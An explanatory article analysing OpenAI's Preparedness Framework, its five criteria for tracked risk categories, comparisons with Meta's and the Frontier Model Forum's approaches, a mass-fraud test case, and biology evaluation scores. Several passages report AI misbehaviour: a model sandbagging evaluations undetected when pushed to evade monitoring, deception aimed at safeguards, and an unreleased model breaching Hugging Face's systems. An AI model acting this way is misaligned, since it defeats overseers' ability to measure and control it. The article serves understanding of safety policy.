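# OpenAI's five-part test for which AI risks it tracks

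## What it means for OpenAI to track a risk

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for looking for severe risks in its most capable AI models, measuring them and deciding what protections they require. OpenAI published version 1, marked "Beta", on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. OpenAI wrote the policy, runs most of the tests under it and makes the decisions. In May 2026, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

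The framework covers only a handful of risks. Models can also give biased answers or make things up, and OpenAI handles those problems in other parts of its safety work. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the framework is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

When OpenAI tracks a risk, it puts a capability on a short list, tests new models for it, and prepares safeguards for when a model becomes good enough at it to be dangerous. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability belongs on the list only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A capability generally has to be on the list to hold up a release by itself.

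### Version 1: four categories, four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help and to carry out AI research. Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. For persuasion, low meant that a model could write text about as convincing as a low-quality article, and critical meant that it could create content able to get almost anyone to act against their own interest. For CBRN threats, low meant that a model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and high meant that it could help someone with an introductory biology course to create a threat. OpenAI admitted that its levels were speculative.

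OpenAI was to score every model twice in each category, once before mitigations (such as training it to refuse dangerous requests) and once after. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or lower in every category, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. It would record the results in a public-facing "Scorecard."

OpenAI explained much less clearly how it had picked the four categories. It gave three reasons for assessing risks separately: a model tuned for one domain may reveal more of what it can do there, specialists can build tests for their own field, and mitigations can target one danger without disrupting everything else. These reasons don't establish which risks belong on the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had looked for a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and that it wanted the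 list to be fairly compact. A reader could not have worked out from this whether OpenAI ought to track a new capability.

OpenAI expected the list to grow. It called the four categories almost certainly incomplete and set up a process for "unknown unknowns", under which its Preparedness team would watch for new dangers and argue for adding them. It did not specify what such an argument would have to establish.

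### The April 2025 list

Version 2 has three Tracked Categories and adds a second tier of five Research Categories. OpenAI studies the Research Categories because they could contribute to severe harm, even though they don't meet the five criteria. Most of the categories in Version 2 come from the four in the earlier version.

| Category in version 1 | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked: cybersecurity |
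| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracked: biological and chemical. Research: nuclear and radiological |
| Model autonomy | Tracked: AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| No category of its own | Research: sandbagging; undermining safeguards |

AI self-improvement is the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging is when a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, typically by doing worse on purpose. Undermining safeguards covers deception and sabotage aimed at the controls around a model. In 2023, OpenAI classified its tests for deception under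 persuasion.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI also cut the four levels to two, High and Critical. It wrote that it dropped low and medium because they had played no operational part in the work. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical capability if it opens a qualitatively new route without ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

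OpenAI's new release rule differs less from the old one than Fortune (2025) suggested. Fortune presented the change as a loosening because OpenAI had earlier said it would release nothing above medium risk, and would now consider releasing models it judged high risk if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. But the old limit applied to the risk score after mitigation. OpenAI (2023) allowed the release of a high-risk model once mitigations had brought it back to medium, and suggested that limiting access to trusted parties might be enough.

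The bigger change is arguably in how OpenAI shows that its safeguards work. In 2023 it planned to rerun the same capability tests on the protected model and measure a lower risk level. By 2025 OpenAI considered that approach flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. This should be better at finding weak spots, since a model may refuse every question in a test and still answer a cleverly worded prompt. But the assessment ends in a judgment that the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI no longer has an overall risk level that must fall before release.

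### From threat model to decision

Tracking starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause severe harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would make the difference. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat model. OpenAI then uses it to define the category's High and Critical thresholds as concrete abilities. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools of 2021 could. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention.

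The duties apply only to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. These include every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) used only inside OpenAI, if they substantially advance what such systems can do. A large enough change in how people can use an existing model also counts. One example is publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone could then alter the model and remove its protections.

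OpenAI first runs a covered model through what it calls scalable evaluations. These are automated tests of proxies that are easier to measure than harm, such as whether the model can troubleshoot the laboratory steps involved in making a pathogen. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. The testers want to find out what a determined adversary could get from the model, so they use its strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

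The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the SAG reviews. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which could mean expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, including evidence about how good the tests are, so the scores don't determine the outcome automatically.

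If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI prepares a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with protections, presents evidence that the protections work, and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI considers harm by malicious users separately from harm that a misaligned model causes on its own. The SAG may then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It also considers what other companies have already released. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

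The SAG only makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. For major deployments, the company has also promised to publish its test results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying.

The protections that a High finding triggers vary considerably by category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and guard against misuse before external release. In cybersecurity, it must do both and also protect against misalignment when the model is used at large scale inside the company. In AI self-improvement, High requires only security controls. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that cybersecurity was the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and objected that OpenAI had not yet decided how to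 respond to Critical capabilities. The objection was fair when version 2 came out, because the entry under Critical for all three categories was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

### What a Research Category gets instead

For a Research Category, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, working on better ways to measure the capability, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The SAG receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes in practice or to the framework. All of this work is aimed at understanding the risk. A Research Category has no High or Critical thresholds and no level at which OpenAI must delay a release, and OpenAI does not have to test for it at each covered deployment.

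The second tier still has some effect, but mostly through the first. For example, if a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category and is also good at undermining safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would work despite that ability. If the model may be sandbagging, the testers should find a way around it or assume a cautiously high estimate of its true ability. Neither requirement would apply without a Tracked Category.

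In September 2026, on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations (sandbag) without being detected. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and would keep investigating. If sandbagging had been a Tracked Category, the company would also have had to decide which threshold, if any, the finding reached, and to show matching safeguards.

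### Choosing a category and crossing a threshold

OpenAI decides whether a kind of capability creates a risk worth tracking separately from whether a particular model has reached High or Critical. The five criteria apply only to the first decision. Similarly, a hospital's decision to screen newborns for a disease is separate from diagnosing a child with it, and a diagnosis gives the hospital no reason to reconsider which diseases it screens for.

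OpenAI's changes in April 2025 show that the risks it tracks can be very different from the ones its models already pose. It put biology and cybersecurity on its new list while reporting that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in such areas. It also stopped evaluating its models for persuasion, although, according to Axios, recent ones had already risen to medium on the old persuasion scale.

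In 2026 OpenAI made a threshold decision that did not change its list of tracked categories. Cybersecurity had been a category since 2023, and OpenAI had first deployed a model that it treated as High in that category in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reported the company's conclusions that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

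Whether this amounted to the "halt" in version 2 is debatable. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under the tighter controls, but OpenAI had not yet made the formal designation and was still defining the controls.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update was made. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. Its title refers to Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems another unreleased OpenAI model had breached. By early December 2026 OpenAI had published no replacement for version 2, so the April 2025 list and the five criteria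 behind it still applied.

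## The five criteria and where they came from

In 2023 OpenAI named four risks to track without giving a rule for choosing them. Version 2 has a rule, and OpenAI took most of it from Meta's Frontier AI Framework, a policy on when Meta would hold back a model or stop developing it. Meta published the framework on 3 February 2025, ten weeks before version 2 came out, and limited it to risks that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable (Meta, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to version 2 that Meta's framework had partly informed its own criteria.

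OpenAI kept "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable" almost word for word. It replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and attached figures to it. Meta had made testing part of "plausible", and OpenAI made it a separate criterion, "measurable".

When it announced version 2, OpenAI wrote that meeting the five criteria makes a capability "a priority for us to prepare in advance". That purpose is narrower than ranking harms by importance. Preparing is much easier when someone can see the danger coming, and it matters most when responding afterwards would be too late. "Measurable" and "instantaneous or irremediable" therefore make some sense as criteria here, though they would be odd in a test of how bad a harm is.

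In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Meta, published a similar list. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four features of the risks for which such policies are "especially valuable". The report surveys the Forum's members' own practices, so it is weak evidence that the criteria are right. It is more useful for showing where the companies' wording differs.

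| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | Plausible: a causal pathway to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Plausible: a causal pathway, with at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate | Credibility: a credible pathway to extreme harm, even an unlikely one |
| Testing | Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm | Part of "plausible" | No equivalent |
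| Size | Severe: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Catastrophic: large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Severity and scale: severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars of damage |
| Comparison | Net new: impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost with existing tools (for example, those of 2021) and without frontier AI | Net new: the same, but with no date and no exclusion of AI | Heightened marginal risk: the model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools |
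| Speed and repair | Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it | The same in substance | Velocity and irreversibility: instantaneous or potentially irreversible, typically with too little warning |

A capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a Tracked Category, though either half of the fifth is enough. OpenAI applies the criteria to "a risk" that the capability creates, so presumably the same risk has to meet all five. Otherwise a capability could qualify because one misuse was easy to test for and a different misuse would be severe. OpenAI also kept some discretion, since it "may decide" to monitor a capability in one tier or the other where it finds a real risk of severe harm.

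OpenAI applies its criteria to whole areas of capability, while Meta applies its criteria to specific outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta listed six such outcomes in 2025. It can therefore stop tracking one kind of cyberattack and keep tracking the others, while OpenAI has to decide whether to track cybersecurity as a whole.

In 2026, Meta replaced the policy with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which kept all four criteria. The framework adds loss of control over AI systems to the risks it covers, and it sets apart a group of possible catastrophes that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. That group closely resembles OpenAI's Research Categories. Meta still has no separate "measurable" criterion, but it now sorts risks partly by whether they can be measured.

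### Plausible and measurable

A capability meets the first criterion if someone can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI makes possible. The explanation has to cover who would cause the harm, what has stopped them so far, what the model would give them and what would happen next. If the model itself is the danger, the explanation has to cover how its abilities would lead to the harm. A general worry that very intelligent systems will turn out badly would not meet the criterion, and neither would a disaster in which the model plays no real part.

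"Plausible" is probably the easiest of the five criteria to meet, because OpenAI set no minimum probability for it. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that some risks are bad enough to include at low probabilities. It also warned developers against being too speculative, but didn't explain how to tell when a risk is too speculative.

Meta's version is harder to meet because it also requires at least one "simulatable" threat scenario, meaning that testers can act out an essential part of the pathway to the catastrophe. In one of its scenarios, a small group of people with low or moderate skills carries out complex laboratory procedures. Researchers could give such people a model and compare their performance with that of a control group without it. If the model doesn't get them through this step, Meta concludes that nobody can use it to bring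 about the catastrophe, because an essential barrier is still in place.

OpenAI's second criterion is similar, but it requires that OpenAI be able to build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Testers can measure an ability that an attacker would need, without acting out any part of an attack, as long as that ability is a good guide to the danger. This is more permissive than Meta's requirement, because a written exam might be enough. It could also be stricter, because a scenario may be easy to simulate and still tell you little about how likely the catastrophe is.

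OpenAI doesn't say how closely a test has to track the harm, and that would be hard to check. Nuclear engineers can estimate risks from how often components have failed. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and that the numbers often come from experts' opinions. Nobody has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes to compare with scores on a virology exam. Meta conceded in 2025 that the science wasn't good enough to give definitive figures for how much a model helps an attacker.

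It is also unclear how finished the tests must be. The framework requires only that OpenAI "can construct or adopt" them, but in its announcement, OpenAI described Tracked Categories as areas where it already has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A newly discovered danger that OpenAI could build a good test for within a year would arguably meet the first description but not the second. The lower requirement should apply because the framework is the actual policy. The higher one would make it very hard to add any risk that OpenAI hadn't already been working on for some time.

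Whether a risk is "measurable" depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. A risk can fail this criterion because it is too vague to test, because the relevant knowledge is secret, or because nobody has yet done the work. Several of the Research Categories are in that group at least partly for reasons like these.

### Severe

In version 2, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The economic figure comes from version 1, not from Meta, which gave no numbers. Version 1 defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Version 2 changed "many individuals" to thousands of people.

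OpenAI said it deliberately set this bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The Frontier Model Forum put large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars. It also cited the UK's National Risk Register, in which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. An attack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic under the UK register but would fall short of OpenAI's bar. Some frontier AI laws also set lower bars, and the difference matters most for persuasion.

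OpenAI did not say how to add up the damage. It set no time period or maximum number of events, so it is unclear whether a thousand attacks over three years, each costing $300 million, would together count as one severe harm. This hardly matters for a pandemic, but it can determine whether harms that build up through many smaller events count as severe.

The third criterion also overlaps with the first, so in practice the five criteria probably amount to four. A capability is "plausible" if there is a causal pathway to severe harm, and it is "severe" if there is a plausible threat model that would create severe harm. It is hard to think of a capability that would meet one and fail the other. OpenAI doesn't distinguish a threat model from a causal pathway, though one could argue that a threat model is more detailed because it has to specify an actor and the actor's resources. Meta's two criteria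 are easier to tell apart, since "plausible" refers to the route to harm and "catastrophic" to its size.

Since a plausible threat model is enough, OpenAI doesn't need evidence that severe harm has happened or that current models could cause it. This is sensible for a policy about preparation. It also means OpenAI can't leave a capability off the list just because it has caused little damage so far.

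### Net new

The fourth criterion requires that nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. This seems to contradict the High threshold, which a model reaches by significantly increasing the risk from an existing route to severe harm. If the route already exists, it is unclear in what sense the harm is new.

To be net-new, an outcome has to be impossible as described, including "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Suppose government laboratories have been able to make a certain weapon for decades, but a person with only basic scientific training can't. A novice making that weapon would be a net-new outcome, even though the weapon and the method are old. Similarly, if breaking into one company takes a skilled team a month, then one person breaking into a thousand companies in a week is a net-new outcome even if every technique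 involved is familiar. So a High model can lead to a net-new outcome by making an old route cheaper or available to more people.

Almost anything counts as net new if it is described narrowly enough. If a model made a severe cyberattack 2% cheaper, nobody could have carried out that attack at that price before. OpenAI set no minimum for the difference in scale, skill or cost. A reasonable reader would require a difference large enough to change how likely the severe harm is, and the word "significantly" in the definition of High supports that reading. But this is an interpretation, and careful people could disagree about how large the difference must be.

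In the criterion, OpenAI compares a model with "existing tools and resources" and gives those available as of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as an example. In the High threshold for biology and chemistry, however, the year is a fixed part of the definition.

A fixed baseline matters because capable models spread. Suppose one company releases a model that can guide novices through making a weapon, and a year later OpenAI develops one that is just as good. OpenAI's model adds almost nothing to what is then on the market, so one could argue that the outcome is no longer net new, but it is still new compared with 2021. Excluding frontier AI from the baseline partly prevents this argument, but a frontier model eventually becomes an ordinary tool that anyone can download. The 2021 date keeps those older models out of the baseline too.

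Meta's first version allowed this excuse. Its criterion mentioned only existing tools and resources, and its glossary described control groups that have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models", so a competitor's careless release could take an outcome out of scope. In its second version, Meta changed the criterion to existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", which largely removes the excuse and brings the criterion close to OpenAI's.

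The Frontier Model Forum calls the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep". Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely than the one before. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but by the tenth the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. With a fixed baseline, the developer of the tenth model has to account for the whole increase.

Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. The Forum noted that they could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors take fewer precautions, and that they don't account for changes unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper by 2030, a developer using a 2021 baseline could wrongly attribute some of the increased danger to its model. According to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, while Microsoft compared its models with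 whatever was currently available, including models that anyone can download.

OpenAI can relax its safeguards against a risk after a rival's careless release, but it keeps the risk category on its list. This is defensible because the danger remains just as worth measuring, even though a rival's recklessness may reduce what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline elsewhere, but its High threshold for self-improvement compares a model's help with how its researchers worked in 2024. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique from spring 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold. The choice of year can greatly affect when a model reaches High, but it doesn't affect whether self-improvement belongs on the list.

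### Instantaneous or irremediable

A risk meets the fifth criterion if people would feel its severe harm as soon as the outcome happens, or if the harm would then be inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it. A risk should fail only if its harm is delayed and can feasibly be remedied.

Mowshowitz had attacked this requirement when Meta proposed it, but he granted that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out of a policy about preparing in advance. The Frontier Model Forum similarly explained that risks meeting this requirement typically come without adequate warning, so developers may not have time to react.

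Because of the word "or", a harm can meet this criterion by being either immediate or impossible to repair. A cyberattack that stopped a country's payment systems for three days would qualify because its effects would be immediate, even if engineers could restore every account. A pollutant that took years to make anyone ill would also qualify if nobody could clean it up.

Taken literally, the first half may cover nearly everything, because OpenAI measures from when the outcome is "realized". If the outcome is the loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, people have already felt it by the time it has happened, even if the losses built up over ten years. For the criterion to exclude anything, one has to consider how the harm develops and whether anyone would have a chance to notice and step in. The Forum's version mentions warning signs explicitly, and OpenAI's would be clearer if it did the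 same.

"Feasible" is also open to argument. OpenAI doesn't say whether stopping a harm counts as feasible if a government could do it in principle but is very unlikely to do it in time.

Meta has been more explicit about what the criterion leaves out. In the second version of its policy on catastrophic risk, it wrote that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly remediable, and that these are still serious but it handles them through other processes rather than under the policy.

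### Mass fraud as a trial of the criteria

AI-assisted mass fraud, which is not one of OpenAI's categories, shows how the criteria work together. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes how criminals already use AI to create fake social media profiles, clone voices and forge identity documents. Official figures exist for the losses, which is rare for harms involving AI.

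Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to online crime in 2025, including more than $17.7 billion to fraud, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists investment fraud as the costliest type, at $8.6 billion. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI, and found 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI thinks these figures may be too low, and victims can't always tell they were talking to a machine.

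Fraud easily meets the first criterion's requirement of a plausible route to harm. In 2025, Meta described a route in which a model runs a whole scam by itself, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than criminals would pay for such services on the black market. Causing *severe* harm this way would take a very large number of scams, but that is plausible.

Whether fraud is measurable is a judgment call. Testers could check whether a model can keep up a deception for weeks with people who have agreed to take part, or run thousands of accounts without detection. But losses also depend on how quickly banks block payments and how wary people are, so a model might do very well on the tests while barely increasing losses.

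Whether AI-enabled fraud meets the third criterion depends on which losses are counted. "Hundreds of billions" presumably means at least $200 billion, and reported AI-related losses would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach that in a year. But many victims never report fraud. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) covers an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that tries to correct for this. The group put all American losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion and AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the reported ones, so their accuracy depends on that multiplier. Even on the higher estimate, AI-enabled fraud would have to grow more than 30-fold. However, OpenAI's threshold isn't limited to losses in one country or one year, as these figures are. It also requires only a plausible threat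 model, and worldwide fraud run by capable AI agents could plausibly reach it.

Fraud at today's scale probably isn't net new, because criminals apparently took most of the $21 billion without much help from AI. The case is stronger for fraud at a much larger scale. In the scam known as "pig butchering", the criminal spends weeks building a relationship before steering the victim into a fake investment, which takes a lot of labour. Meta's second version describes models that manage tens of thousands of realistic accounts at once and launder the proceeds with little human involvement. Fraud on that scale and at that cost would arguably be net new, even though fraud itself is very old.

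The fifth criterion is the hardest to apply. A single victim's loss can be sudden and permanent, which meets the fifth criterion, but it fails the third because it is nowhere near severe in OpenAI's sense. The average loss in the AI-related complaints was about $40,000, which could be a household's savings. The national total might one day be severe enough to meet the third criterion, but it would probably fail the fifth because it would build up over months or years. The FBI would publish figures along the way, and banks, platforms and AI companies would have time to respond. Even if the money already stolen could not be recovered, most of the later thefts could still be prevented.

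Diffuse harm can therefore fail the test even when the total is enormous. Meta reached the opposite conclusion about large-scale fraud under nearly the same criteria, adding it to its list in 2025 and keeping it there in 2026. Its entry gives a scenario and examples of the abilities involved, but no argument that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Meta also sets no dollar threshold for fraud.

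### Dangers nobody has named

Mowshowitz was more worried about dangers that, unlike fraud, have no name or statistics. He objected that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks, and he thought that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail was "doomed". The approach might work for models whose actions their developers can anticipate, but it would fail with a system more capable than the people listing the threats, because that system could find a route they hadn't thought of. He also pointed out that a risk doesn't go away because there are no good measurements of it.

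Tracking a capability can lead to burdensome duties, so people need a way to tell when those duties apply. After the breach of Hugging Face and the warning about Astra in August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and introduced monitoring that used roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a company had to do this whenever someone feared an unspecified danger, it would either never release anything or, more likely, ignore the rule. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether it had kept its promise.

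Mowshowitz, however, wanted OpenAI to define High and Critical levels for the Research Categories as well, judge them qualitatively until better tests exist, and treat a model as High if it might well be. That is more specific than a rule triggered by any vague fear. OpenAI already uses judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it tightened its controls on Astra when it couldn't rule out Critical capability, so it can act on a suspicion without a precise measurement. The need for something testable is therefore a good reason to require a named threat, but a weaker reason to require a mature test.

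The Research Categories cover some of the remaining dangers, those that OpenAI can name but can't yet measure well, but they don't help with dangers that nobody has named. Version 1 had a process for "unknown unknowns", but someone still had to identify a danger and argue for adding it. In Version 2, OpenAI drops that explicit process and promises to review the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. Meta admits in its second version that it can't anticipate every threat, but commits to periodic workshops with experts to look for new ones. A company can evidently use criteria like these and still search regularly for risks they miss.

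Tracking a risk doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will prevent it, either. OpenAI had been tracking cybersecurity risks since 2023, but one of its unreleased models still broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

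## Biological and chemical weapons: the clearest fit

Of the areas OpenAI tracks, biology and chemistry probably meet the five criteria most clearly. The category covers a model's ability to speed up research in these fields and make it accessible to more people, which is mostly beneficial. OpenAI based its two thresholds on the ways this ability could cause harm.

The High threshold concerns novices and known weapons. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field as a novice, so a novice here is closer to a biology undergraduate than to a random member of the public. OpenAI worries that familiar kinds of terrorist attacks would become more likely and more frequent.

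The Critical threshold covers new weapons, such as an agent as dangerous as those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which OpenAI describes as deadly and easy to transmit. OpenAI wrote that spreading the ability to create such an agent could cause millions of deaths. A model also reaches Critical if it can run the whole laboratory process by itself, whether the biological threat it makes is new or already regulated.

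### Plausible, severe and hard to undo

The "plausible" criterion requires a route from the model to the harm, and OpenAI has a fairly specific one for biological and chemical weapons. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main things holding novices back is a lack of laboratory skill. The skills it has in mind are mainly tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. A model that answered questions like an experienced colleague would remove part of that obstacle.

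OpenAI conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. It also noted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. But the criterion sets no minimum probability, so this uncertainty doesn't rule out tracking the risk.

The Critical scenario clearly meets the "severe" criterion, since millions of deaths would far exceed OpenAI's bar of thousands. High is a little less clear, because OpenAI attaches no casualty figure to that threshold, and an attack with a known agent could kill a handful of people or a great many, depending on the agent and how well the attacker used it. But the criterion requires only one plausible threat model in the whole area that would cause severe harm, and an attacker spreading a contagious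 disease is surely one.

The fifth criterion is slightly harder to meet. An infection takes time to show itself, so people might not feel the harm of a biological attack at once. The argument therefore depends on the other half of the criterion, "irremediable", and it is strongest for new agents, against which OpenAI says society has few safeguards. Doctors may already have treatments or vaccines for a known agent. Even then, some people would fall ill before anyone knew about the attack, and nobody would have the years of published loss figures that give banks and platforms a chance to react to fraud. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would not be acceptable to wait and see whether a biological attack occurs before settling on safeguards.

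### How the High threshold repeats "net new"

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry includes the "net new" criterion almost unchanged. It counts only "counterfactual" assistance, meaning help beyond what a novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The net-new outcome here is that a novice can make a known weapon.

So a test of whether a model has reached High also tests whether the net-new outcome has arrived. Until then, "net new" is a forecast about what models will be able to do for novices, and it comes true more or less by definition when a model reaches High. The criterion is very hard to fail in this category, because anyone arguing that biology isn't net new would have to argue that no model will ever reach High.

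The Critical threshold has no 2021 clause. It relies on the word "enable" and on the novelty of the threat, which is enough for a biological or chemical agent that doesn't exist yet. The automated laboratory is a less clear case, because the model might produce something that skilled people can already make, and the new element would be that it could do so without them.

Because of this repetition, each model should be compared with a novice using 2021 tools. Comparisons with the previous model or with an expert are only proxies for that comparison, and they make up most of OpenAI's evidence.

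### What the biology evaluations test

OpenAI used four written tests to assess whether GPT-6 Astra had High capability. All four check whether a model can do the troubleshooting that a novice would otherwise need a colleague for. OpenAI set a threshold for each test based on how well human experts did.

| Test | What the model has to do | OpenAI's mark | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
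|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions, some with images) | Pick out every true statement about a laboratory problem, and no false ones | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | Explain how to fix an error in a commonly published procedure | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 multiple-choice questions) | Answer questions that are obscure to people outside the field or without hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
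| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | Find and correct errors in procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted Astra as above the mark on three of the four tests. Astra refuses many questions because of its safety training, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound. Without that adjustment, Astra passes only two of the tests. On the tacit knowledge test, the adjustment adds 16 correct answers out of 60 questions.

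The results also depend on which expert score OpenAI uses for comparison. For three of the tests, the mark is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For tacit knowledge, it is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question, which is harder to beat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier model, the 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on that test. Astra would have matched that score without any adjustment. These choices don't make the tests useless, but the number a model "passes" depends a good deal on decisions that reasonable people could make differently.

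OpenAI thinks two of the tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to show which model is stronger. It is considering retiring both.

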